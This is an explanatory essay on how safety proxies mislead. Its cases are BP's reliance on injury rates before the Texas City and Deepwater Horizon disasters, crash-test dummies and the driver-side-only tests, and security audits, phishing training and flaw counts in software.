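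Even deaths made little difference to that rate. The official US injury rate leaves them out, and BP's version counted each death as one injury, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Accidents at Texas City killed three workers in 2004, and a ruptured pipe caused a fire that cost $30 million, but the site's bonuses still went up.

### Warnings that BP already had

BP's managers had been warned about the danger at the Texas City refinery. In 2002 an internal study warned of a possible major accident after more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years, though it called the refinery's personal safety excellent. Consultants who surveyed the workforce in late 2004 found that workers considered managers "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. On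 March 17, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery summarised the consultants' findings for his supervisors and told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

The injury rate appears to have influenced BP's decisions about Texas City, although BP also had financial reasons to leave the refinery as it was. The best evidence is the account of the vice-president responsible for safety in BP's refining business, who told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but had not done so because injury rates had improved. The executives seem to have treated the injury rate as if it were safety itself, a mistake known as surrogation, even though they had evidence that the refinery was unsafe.

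The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also puts much of the blame on cost cutting. BP set out to cut the refinery's fixed costs by 25% in 1999, and its London executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005. About half or more of that second cut went ahead. A good injury rate is convenient for an executive who wants to save money, and nobody can now say how much of the inaction came from sincere confusion. The Baker panel was more cautious about motives and did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs.

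Both investigations concluded that BP had taken improving injury rates as evidence that its processes were safe. The Baker panel wrote that this had created "a false sense of confidence", and added that BP was not the only company to use injury rates this way. The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high, so a refinery with few injuries but many leaks was less likely to be inspected.

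### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, gas and oil burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that the contractor Transocean operated for BP. Eleven workers died. *Process-safety oversights highlighted in Deepwater and Texas City* (2012), an article in the safety trade magazine SHP, summarised the preliminary findings that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board presented in July 2012. The board found that, once again, the companies had relied too heavily on injury figures. Their safety documents paid close attention to hazards such as working at height but too little to major accidents. Their plans for preventing a disaster depended on the crew taking the right manual action quickly. They had also failed to act on findings about an earlier "kick", a surge of oil or gas into the well that can come before a blowout.

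Chemical Safety Board investigator Cheryl MacKenzie spoke of an "eerie resemblance" between the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon disasters, particularly because both explosions coincided with events to celebrate the workers' injury records. This coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that watch their injury rates closely probably hold many such events, and nearly all of them pass without incident. The celebrations show what the companies chose to honour, but they don't establish that the choice caused either explosion.

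The repetition is also troubling because BP had received the findings of two major investigations three years earlier, in 2007, and both had explained that injury rates do not measure the risk of an explosion. According to SHP, the Board's investigators concluded that good process-safety indicators might have revealed many of the rig's weaknesses in advance. The benefit is uncertain because Texas City had some of those indicators and its managers did not act on them.

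### The arithmetic of injury rates

In the United States the usual measure is the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR:

TRIR = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A work-related injury or illness is recordable if it needs more than first aid, causes loss of consciousness, or leads to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The rate is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year, so it can be read as cases per 100 workers per year.

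A firm with 100 full-time employees and one recordable injury in a year has a rate of 1 × 200,000 ÷ 200,000 = 1.0. Because this rate is based on a single injury, the firm's true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, assuming injuries occur independently and with the same small probability in every hour of work. This range is a 95% confidence interval. At a true rate of 0.03, the firm would have only a 2.5% chance of one or more injuries in the year, and at 5.6 it would have only a 2.5% chance of one or none.

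Suppose the firm's true rate is exactly 1.0 and its safety never changes. The firm will still have no injuries in 37% of years and two or more in 26%. If a manager's bonus depends on the rate, it will rise and fall by chance.

Injury rates are more precise at larger firms, but they can still be too imprecise to compare. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) compares two invented companies. One has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. Their plausible ranges, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap too much for anyone to be confident that the second company is really safer. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, a year's labour from some 150,000 people.

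### Do injury rates predict deaths?

Hallowell and colleagues also tested the injury rate using monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. For each company, they fitted several statistical models to its past injury rates, kept the best one, and checked how well it predicted data not used to fit it. They used simulations to estimate how much of the variation in the rate was due to chance. They concluded that 96–98% of it was, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate could reasonably predict its future rate. They found no discernible link between the injury rate and deaths.

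The size of the dataset is doubtful. The paper gives the dataset's length as 17 years in one place and 15 in another, and its total as 3.26 trillion hours of work. Across ten companies, that would mean roughly ten million full-time workers at each, which no construction company has. The total is almost certainly too high, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. The confidence intervals don't depend on it, but the finding about deaths does to some extent, because fewer hours would mean fewer deaths from which to detect a link.

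That finding should also be treated with caution because, if the injury rate is nearly all noise, it will show little correlation with anything, even things that are related to injuries. The study is a good reason not to forecast deaths at one company from its injury rate, but it is weaker support for the paper's larger claim that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons.

*Take with a large pinch of salt*, Cooper's review of the case against injury rates, finds other research divided. A 2003 study of Australian mining reported that deaths persisted while lost-time injuries declined. But American government researchers, using data from more than 25,000 mining establishments, found strong evidence that such rates can predict future deaths. Cooper concludes that the question remains unsettled. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because pooling thousands of sites averages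 out much of the random variation that dominates a single firm's rate. For major accidents, as opposed to individual deaths, Cooper cites a 2005 judgment by a safety committee of oil and gas producers that injury rates had little predictive value.

Cooper is more worried about whether injuries are reported honestly. He cites British estimates that workers fail to report between 57% and 80% of incidents, and research suggesting that employers report only about half of the recordable ones to the regulator. The boundary between first aid, which doesn't count, and medical treatment, which does, also leaves plenty of room to classify injuries so that they aren't counted. Not reporting an injury lowers the rate as much as preventing it, and costs much less.

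Injury rates are still useful. They are easy to understand and defined the same way across industries, and over long periods they can show whether work in a whole industry is getting safer. A company that stopped counting injuries might not notice repeated accidents such as falls from ladders.

### Four tiers of process-safety indicators

The obvious remedy was to count leaks and neglected maintenance as well as injuries. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, and the United Steelworkers union to develop common indicators of process safety. The Institute published its recommended practice on these indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010, the same month as the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

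The practice has four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count harm or escapes that have already happened, which safety engineers call lagging indicators. Tiers 3 and 4 contain more of the early warnings, or leading indicators. The table applies the tiers to Texas City as it was before the practice existed.

| Tier | What a company counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | The ruptured pipe and $30 million fire of March 2004 |
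| 2 | Smaller releases above a set threshold | Probably some of the 607 escapes of material in 2004 |
| 3 | Close calls, such as exceeding a safe operating limit | Liquid above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the tower's start-ups in five years |
| 4 | Whether staff carry out safety work | Only 33% of follow-up tasks from process-safety investigations complete at the end of 2004 |

The Tier 3 example concerns the tower that overflowed in March 2005. Operators had not reported the high levels in the tower, and managers had not looked for them in the computer records. A monthly count of high levels would have been a far more relevant warning than a count of minor injuries.

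The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, which covers decisions from 2012 and 2013, praised the practice's framework of tiers, its requirement to publish Tier 1 and 2 figures, and its inclusion of contractors, who may make up half of the workforce and often work during dangerous periods such as start-ups. But the Board found that the practice fell well short of what it had requested. The union had walked out in 2009 because company representatives dominated the committee, which also lacked experts in statistics.

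Had statisticians been involved, they might have objected to Tiers 1 and 2. The Board thought that serious releases were probably too rare to give useful figures for a single site, or even for most companies. The 100-person firm had a milder form of the same problem. Tier 3 and 4 events are much more common, but the practice did not standardise them, so outsiders could not use them to compare refineries.

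Tier 4 figures are also easy to improve without improving safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the maintenance system at Texas City allowed staff to close a work order even if nobody had repaired anything. The 95% completion rate in 2002, when bonuses still depended on it, may therefore have included work orders closed without repairs. A company that pays for completed tasks needs to inspect the equipment to confirm that the work was done.

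The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has since become more satisfied. In 2013 it accepted BP's evidence that senior executives were using a range of process-safety indicators, including fires, leaks and overdue inspections, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013). The third edition of the industry's practice, published in 2021, requires companies to weight releases by severity. In 2022 the Board closed its recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action", according to its anniversary digest, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Weighting gets more information from each release, but serious releases are still too rare for a single refinery to track its progress by them.

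### What companies still report

Injury rates remain the standard way to describe safety to investors. *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks* (Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 corporate reports from 2021, mostly by construction and energy companies. The total recordable incident rate appeared in 80% of the reports and a death rate in 70%. Although 38% mentioned leading indicators, only three companies published any data on them.

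The researchers chose the reports partly for convenience, so the percentages may not hold for other companies. They also looked at worker safety in general, not at whether refiners publish their Tier 1 and 2 releases elsewhere. Companies are unlikely to stop reporting the recordable injury rate soon, because all three reporting standards the researchers compared call for it. Some of the 40 companies even belonged to the research alliance that had published the case against the rate in November 2020.

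## Car crash tests with one dummy and one side

Unlike an injury rate, a crash test lets a regulator judge a car before anyone gets hurt in it. But each test reproduces only one kind of collision, and manufacturers know in advance which one. Researchers in the United States have twice checked conditions that a test left out. A federal test used dummies of only one size, and a test run by an insurers' institute struck only the driver's side. Both tests led to much safer cars, but some people benefited far more than others.

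### The side-impact dummy

In September 1994 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, began phasing in a test that simulates a side collision at nearly a right angle. One dummy sits in the driver's seat and another in the back, and sensors measure the blow to their chests. Chest injuries were among the main causes of death in such crashes.

Both dummies were 5 feet 8 inches tall and weighed 169 pounds, like an average American man of the 1960s. NHTSA chose that size largely to save money, as Jane Wu explains in *Essays on the Role of Metrics in Innovation* (2022). The agency built the dummy from parts of an older frontal-crash dummy, whose designers had followed the US Air Force in using the average man. By 1994 men made up only 51% of licensed drivers, and the average man had gained about 13 pounds.

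Military engineers' first dummy, Sierra Sam, was built like an unusually large man because they wanted to test ejection seats to the limit. Critics found it too unrepresentative, and later designers switched to an average build. An average dummy is a reasonable choice if there can be only one, but it gives a manufacturer no direct information about how well a car protects anyone much smaller or larger.

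### Who benefited from the rule

Manufacturers usually redesign a model every four or five years, so some could respond to the rule at once while others had to wait. Wu could therefore compare redesigned cars with those not yet redesigned, on the same roads and in the same years. NHTSA's crash investigators record people's height and weight. In the 2022 version of the study, Wu counted people as dummy-sized if they were within about 5 centimetres and 9 kilograms of the dummy.

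The published version, Wu's *Measurement for Dummies* (*Management Science*, 2025), covers more than 29,000 crashes between 1991 and 2007, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*. After the rule, the risk of death fell by about 72% for dummy-sized people and by about 41% for everyone else.

A reduction of 41% for people the dummy did not represent is a large benefit. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that side-impact deaths fell by 44% overall. If these figures and the 72% reduction for dummy-sized people come from the same comparison, dummy-sized people would have made up about a tenth of the deaths expected without the rule, because 10% × 72% + 90% × 41% is about 44%. Out of every 100 expected deaths, the rule would then have prevented about 7 among dummy-sized people and 37 among everyone else, so most of the people it saved would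 not have been the dummy's size. If everyone had benefited as much as dummy-sized people did, the rule would have prevented 72 deaths out of every 100, though nobody knows whether engineers could have achieved that.

The gap depended more on body size than on sex. In the 2022 version, women of the dummy's size also got the extra benefit. But fewer women than men are that size, so a test can favour men even if nobody intends it to.

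### Which manufacturers protected everyone

Wu suspected that the averages hid two kinds of manufacturer, and looked for differences in their commitment to safety and their skill in measurement. Wu gauged commitment by checking whether a company had acted on a known safety problem before the government ordered a recall. Wu gauged skill by counting how often nearly 4,000 car-related patents issued before 1994 cited scientific research on measurement and testing. Wu reasoned that a company whose inventors drew on such research probably had the equipment to test its designs on more than one type of body, and did so routinely.

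Manufacturers with both traits reduced deaths by about 54% among people of all sizes. Manufacturers with neither reduced them by about 63% among dummy-sized people, but had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people of other sizes. A regulator who checked only dummy-sized people would have seen nothing wrong with these manufacturers' cars.

Designing for the dummy alone also made some cars heavier. Companies without a testing culture relied on steel reinforcements and thicker padding, which added about 39 pounds to a car and, by Wu's estimate, reduced its fuel economy by about one mile per gallon. Companies with more measurement expertise tended to avoid the extra weight. Wu suggests that they could measure the benefits of lighter, more expensive materials well enough to justify buying them.

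Wu concludes that only firms with both traits made the broad improvements that the regulator wanted. The experiments on surrogation suggest that having a measure can distract managers from the goal. Wu's results suggest that a company may also care about the goal but be unable to assess its progress beyond what the measure covers. For example, a manufacturer that wanted to protect small drivers would struggle to do so reliably without any way to test how a crash affects a small body.

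### How strong the evidence is

The rule did not apply to a random set of cars, so other changes might explain part of the result. Wu ran two checks in the 2022 version. Redesigned cars showed no comparable fall in deaths from frontal and rear crashes, or among people in seats where the test placed no dummy, so safer roads or more careful drivers are unlikely to explain the drop. Other features that arrived with the redesigns are harder to rule out. Side airbags, for example, were spreading in the same years and might have suited people of average build for reasons unrelated to the test.

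The comparison between manufacturers is weaker evidence. Companies that fix faults early and read measurement science may also sell more expensive cars or employ more engineers. Wu's data can show that these companies protected a wider range of people, but not that a careless manufacturer would do the same if it hired measurement specialists.

Other people may also have benefited, even though the estimated benefit was not statistically significant. In the 2022 version, Wu sorted manufacturers differently, for instance by how much their annual reports discussed safety. Among those that discussed it least, the estimated risk of death for people unlike the dummy fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 3.6%. The margin of error runs roughly from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.6, so these manufacturers may have given other people no extra protection, or quite a lot. A similar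 contrast between manufacturers appears in both versions, which is somewhat reassuring, although Wu measured their traits differently.

NHTSA later upgraded the side-impact rule. It replaced the single dummy with two, one the size of an average man and the other the size of a small woman, and added a test that simulates a crash into a pole or tree.

### The passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, runs crash tests and publishes the ratings. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the outer 25% of its front. This imitates clipping a tree or another car. The test is hard because the impact bypasses the car's main front structure. The older moderate overlap test involves 40% of the car's width, and most models had earned good ratings on it for more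 than a decade.

Manufacturers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. But the Institute always crashed the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when its engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only the Hyundai Tucson again did well enough for a good rating.

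The table shows the rating each SUV would have received for its passenger side, on a scale of good, acceptable, marginal and poor. It also shows whether the two sides looked alike after engineers removed the bumper covers and other outer parts. "Intrusion" is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| SUV | Passenger-side rating | Did the sides look alike? | Passenger-side structure compared with driver's side |
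|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Yes | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Yes | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | No | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | No | 13 inches more intrusion |

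The RAV4's passenger door came open, which could let a person fall out in a real crash. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely.

Six of the seven SUVs scored lower on the passenger's side, but only four had a clearly weaker structure there, so the scores overstate how many manufacturers had strengthened only one side. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but it lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. Some difference is also natural, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side.

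Inspection would have identified only two of those four. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, and the Institute thinks their makers had probably used a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness on the driver's side. Neither change would be visible, so the weakness could be found only by crashing the untested side. Testing a condition close to the one measured can also be a useful check on other safety figures.

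David Zuby, the Institute's chief research officer, said it was unsurprising that manufacturers had started with the side the Institute tested, and that "we encouraged them to do that in the short term" if it let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was a sensible priority, since many cars carry only a driver. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good small overlap rating could easily have assumed that it applied to both front seats.

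The gap also suggests how much the test helped drivers. If the RAV4's weaker side resembles what the driver's side would have been without the test, the test reduced intrusion on the driver's side by about 13 inches, which makes serious injury less likely. The test very probably saved lives, but the evidence is less direct than Wu's because the Institute's article gives the number of vehicles redesigned, not the number of lives saved.

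The Institute began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and made it a condition of its top award for 2018. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, which suggests that protecting both sides was not especially difficult once manufacturers had a reason to do it. However, the makers of these cars had known since at least June 2016 that such a rating might be coming, and the cars can't be compared directly with the seven small SUVs.

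### Testing a side at random

The Institute found no such gap in the older moderate overlap test when it crashed the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4. Both SUVs would have earned a good rating. IIHS researcher Becky Mueller pointed out that many models are sold around the world, and that countries where people drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the opposite side of the car. Nobody else ran the small overlap test, and the Institute normally ran it only on the driver's side, so the RAV4 protected its passenger badly in that type of crash.

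A rating body could get a similar effect by choosing the side at random on the day of the test. Suppose a good rating brings a manufacturer an extra $100 million, and strengthening each side costs $30 million. If the manufacturer knows the test will be on the driver's side, it does best by strengthening only that side, for a gain of $70 million. If the tester tosses a coin, strengthening only one side brings in $50 million on average, for a gain of $20 million. Strengthening both sides guarantees the rating and gains $40 million, so the manufacturer now does best by protecting both the driver and the passenger.

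The coin toss can also make cars less safe. If strengthening each side cost $60 million, a manufacturer facing a fixed test would still strengthen the driver's side and gain $40 million. With a coin toss, it would lose $10 million on average by strengthening one side and $20 million by strengthening both, so it would strengthen neither. A random test is better than a fixed one only if a good rating is worth more than twice the cost of strengthening a side. Crashing both sides and requiring both to do well works under the same condition but destroys twice as many cars.

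Random testing would also be unfair to buyers if it decided the published rating, because a car like the RAV4 would be rated good or poor by luck. It might be better to keep testing the driver's side of every model and also test the passenger's side of a few models chosen at random, with a heavy penalty for a large gap between the two sides.

### The female dummy

The passenger-side test still uses a dummy modelled on an average man. American crash tests include a small female dummy, but *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women* (McMurray and McAvoy, 2025) reports that testers seldom put it in the driver's seat. The female dummy for frontal crashes is largely based on the male one, apart from its dimensions and pelvis.

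In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation released the design of a more lifelike female crash test dummy, the THOR-05F. It has more than 150 sensors and can collect three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025), the department promised only to consider the dummy for official tests and ratings after a further rule, though some news reports said the government had approved it or was even requiring car companies to use it. NBC News, in *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*, did not expect it to be used in new-car testing until 2027 or 2028.

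Maria Weston Kuhn, a law student who has campaigned for the dummy since a seat belt ruptured her intestines in a crash, told McMurray and McAvoy she feared that "everybody will throw up their hands and say we've won". Her worry is reasonable, because a published design protects no one until manufacturers change their cars. The work has also been slow. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the first prototypes to 2015–2018. Rear-seat crash tests then broke parts of the dummy's chest, which engineers had to redesign. A new female dummy for side crashes is further behind.

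Laboratory tests, as well as statistics about past crashes, support testing with female dummies. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4 with dummies of an average woman and an average man. In real crashes, both seats had protected men's and women's necks differently. In tests at 16 kilometres per hour, the two dummies responded so differently that results for one sex were not an adequate guide to the other. The study covered only two seats and one kind of low-speed crash. Its female dummy also represented an average woman, whereas the THOR-05F represents a woman smaller than about 95% of women. Even a perfect THOR-05F would therefore add only one more body size.

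The Institute thinks a new dummy would not be enough. *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* (Jermakian, 2022) describes its study of injuries in frontal crashes. Women were three times as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to suffer a serious one. When the researchers looked only at single-car crashes and collisions between vehicles of similar size, injuries to the head and chest, which are the most often fatal, were about equally likely for both sexes. Women still had twice the odds of a moderate injury, mostly to the lower leg and foot.

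Jermakian concludes that much of the difference comes from the vehicles women drive and the crashes they are in, since men tend to drive heavier vehicles. Changing the dummy can't fix that, but automatic braking and devices that limit speeding can help. This is a good argument about deaths, but a crash rating measures how well a car protects its occupants, so a heavy pickup can earn an excellent rating while being dangerous to the driver of a small car.

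Recent figures on deaths also support the Institute. McMurray and McAvoy repeat the common claim that women are 17% more likely than men to die in a car crash. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) traces that number to a 2013 study of mostly older cars. In similar crashes, women in the front seats of 2010–2020 models had a 6.3% higher risk of death than men. The difference was 18.3% in earlier models, and most of the reduction came before the new dummy existed.

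The argument is less convincing for leg and foot injuries. Jermakian doubts that a smaller version of the current dummy would reveal anything new about them, but accepts that more advanced dummies might one day. NHTSA is designing the THOR-05F partly to assess lower-leg injuries, but hasn't finished working out which sensor readings correspond to which injuries. Some American carmakers object that the dummy may exaggerate the risk of injury, and planned crash tests should help settle that. In a law-review essay, Vogel (2026) is more critical of existing tests and argues that we can't learn enough from dummies to fully understand the risks women face.

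Jermakian and Vogel at least agree that one dummy can't represent everyone. The Institute is therefore developing computer simulations that can test the same car with any number of different bodies. If testers drew those bodies at random and kept the selection secret, a manufacturer would gain little by designing for one size. The simulations would first have to predict real injuries accurately, and NHTSA is still validating its computer model of an average woman.

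## Certificates, training and bug counts in software security

A laboratory can crash a car to measure how well it protects its driver, but no company can test its computers against every possible attack. A year without a known break-in may only mean that nobody noticed one. Firms that want to show their systems are secure therefore tend to count the work they have done: audits passed, employees trained and software flaws fixed. This work can make a company safer, but the counts don't measure by how much.

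### What a security audit examines

Retailers that accept payment cards must follow the card industry's standard, PCI DSS. Every year, an assessor checks that a large retailer encrypts card numbers, limits who can see them and tests its defences, among other things. These precautions are sensible, but the assessor examines only the systems that handle card data and those connected to them, and usually inspects only a sample of the machines. The certificate describes those systems as they were at the time of the assessment.

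Software companies more often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights points out that even a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". The company chooses which systems the report covers. It may leave out an old server, and a customer who sees only "SOC 2" on the company's website will not know.

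In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers belonging to customers of the American retailer Target. Its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, said Target had been certified under the card standard that September, about two months before the thefts began. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee later concluded that the thieves had got in with a heating and refrigeration contractor's login details, and that Target appeared to have missed several automatic warnings from its own security software. An assessor can easily confirm that a company has such software, but not that staff will respond to its warnings. Either Target had stopped meeting the standard within weeks or the standard was not enough to stop the thieves, so the certificate was not a reliable sign that customers' card numbers were safe.

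### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

A certificate can still be useful if it forces careless companies to meet a minimum standard, and there is some evidence that it does. Verizon, which investigates card thefts and sells security services, reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant with the card standard at the time of the breach. But it also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant within a year of passing. Most breached companies would therefore have failed the test even if the standard offered no protection, though it is much less likely that all of them would have failed by chance. They probably all failed both because compliance helps and because investigators, who already know that thieves got in, search harder for faults than the assessor did.

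The British government says that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of the difference may arise because organisations that seek the certificate are more careful to begin with. But the certificate also requires steps such as installing updates promptly, which very likely prevent some claims. Because the certificate sets a minimum standard, it is a good reason to avoid suppliers that lack it, but it is much less useful for judging which of two certified suppliers is safer.

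### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, of helping clients get reports they had not earned. Deepdelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company produced fake evidence, wrote conclusions that auditors approved without proper checks, and told clients they were 100% compliant when they had skipped major requirements. In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), IANS treats the claims as unproven and warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could themselves be liable. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the investor that had backed it. The departure doesn't prove the allegations, and Captain Compliance itself sells privacy-compliance services.

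If the allegations are true, this was fraud, which goes well beyond proxy substitution. But the way customers use certificates would have made the fraud easier. Delve promised certificates in days instead of months. A company that wants better security should be suspicious of such speed, but one that only needs a document to close a sale has good reason to choose the fastest provider. Its customers are unlikely to notice that a certificate is fraudulent if they only check that it exists.

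### A trial of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers run a yearly security course and can report the share of staff who have completed it. They also send fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The best evidence on whether such training works comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which covered 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American health-care organisation, over eight months of test emails in 2023.

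On average, 83.7% of the employees were up to date with their yearly course when a test email arrived. That figure would look good in a compliance report, but knowing whether an employee was up to date was almost useless for predicting whether they would click. People who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Nearly everyone had presumably taken the course at some point, so the comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit from the first time. But earlier research suggests that people forget most of what they learn within months, which makes a lasting benefit unlikely.

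UC San Diego Health tested the training pages more strictly. It randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950 and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four of the groups, people who clicked saw a training page. Each group's page had either written advice or a series of questions, and was either general or specific to the email they had clicked on. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error message.

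The four trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If training reduces the click rate from 13.7% to 12%, and an attacker emails ten employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls only from 77% to 72%. If the attacker emails fifty, the chance stays above 99%.

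One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and only 24% were completed. Most staff also see no training page in a given month, because only those who click are shown one. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

A manager who raised the training completion rate from 24% to 100% would have little reason to expect a similar improvement in security. People who completed a question-based session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who saw one and left early, but each completed session of written advice was associated with 18.5% higher odds. Neither comparison was randomized. For example, only people who click repeatedly get the chance to complete several sessions, so the written advice may not have done any harm.

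Other trials also found little benefit from training. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain and colleagues (2021) gave a training page to half of the participants at a large company. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more test emails, compared with 647 in the other half. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain and colleagues (2024) found that training helped slightly, but according to Ho and colleagues, it helped no more than an email warning of consequences for people who failed again. This suggests that most of the benefit came from being reminded that phishing exists.

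A small effect may still be worth having in a large organisation. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its defences stopped 99.9% of the rest, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still reach staff each month. If all of them were phishing emails, and training reduced clicks on them by the same 1.7 points, it would prevent about 255 clicks a month. An organisation can't tell from a completion rate whether that reduction justifies the staff time.

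Many employers would have to keep training their staff anyway. Regulations and insurers' guidelines often call for it, and the US Department of Health and Human Services recommends yearly courses and monthly test emails for medium and large health-care organisations. An employer can honestly report meeting such a requirement, as long as it doesn't present the completion rate as evidence that its staff can resist an attack.

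### Why a click rate depends on the test email

The share of staff who click on a fake email depends heavily on which email they receive, though it seems a better measure than the share who finish a course because it records what people do. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy, a gap 17 times as large as the average effect of training.

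A security team could therefore send the vacation email in January and the password email in December, and report that clicks had fallen by 94% even though nobody had learned anything. This could happen unintentionally if the team ran out of good ideas for fake emails by the end of the year. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies that found falling click rates had no untrained group for comparison, so less convincing emails could explain part of the improvement. Teams can avoid this problem by sending the same email at the same time to trained staff and a randomly chosen untrained group, and reporting the difference in click rates. Few organisations do this, perhaps because a difference of 1.7 points is much less impressive than a fall of 94%.

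### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Software companies and their customers also count flaws in programs. A public catalogue called CVE gives each known security flaw its own number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data about flaws, had counted 100,222 new ones for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the current volume to people searching for flaws with AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, the count has also grown partly because the CVE programme now lets more organisations issue CVE numbers. Neither explanation implies that software has become less secure.

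A flaw does harm when an attacker exploits it. VulnCheck says that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so if the total doubles, the number exploited doubles too, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Narrower counts also show an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws by 27 November, against 224 in 2025. The number of exploited flaws is closer to an outcome measure than the number discovered, but it doesn't count victims, and one exploited flaw in a popular program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones.

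Software vendors try to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in a single day (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). The previous record, set a month earlier, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number. Attackers were known to have exploited only one of the October flaws before the fixes came out, so nearly all of this work was preventive. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many flaws.

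But a fix protects customers only after they install it, and Krebs notes that such large batches strain companies' security teams further. Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to do this faster. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A company that takes a month to install updates could therefore be in more danger for a few weeks after a record batch of fixes than it was before.

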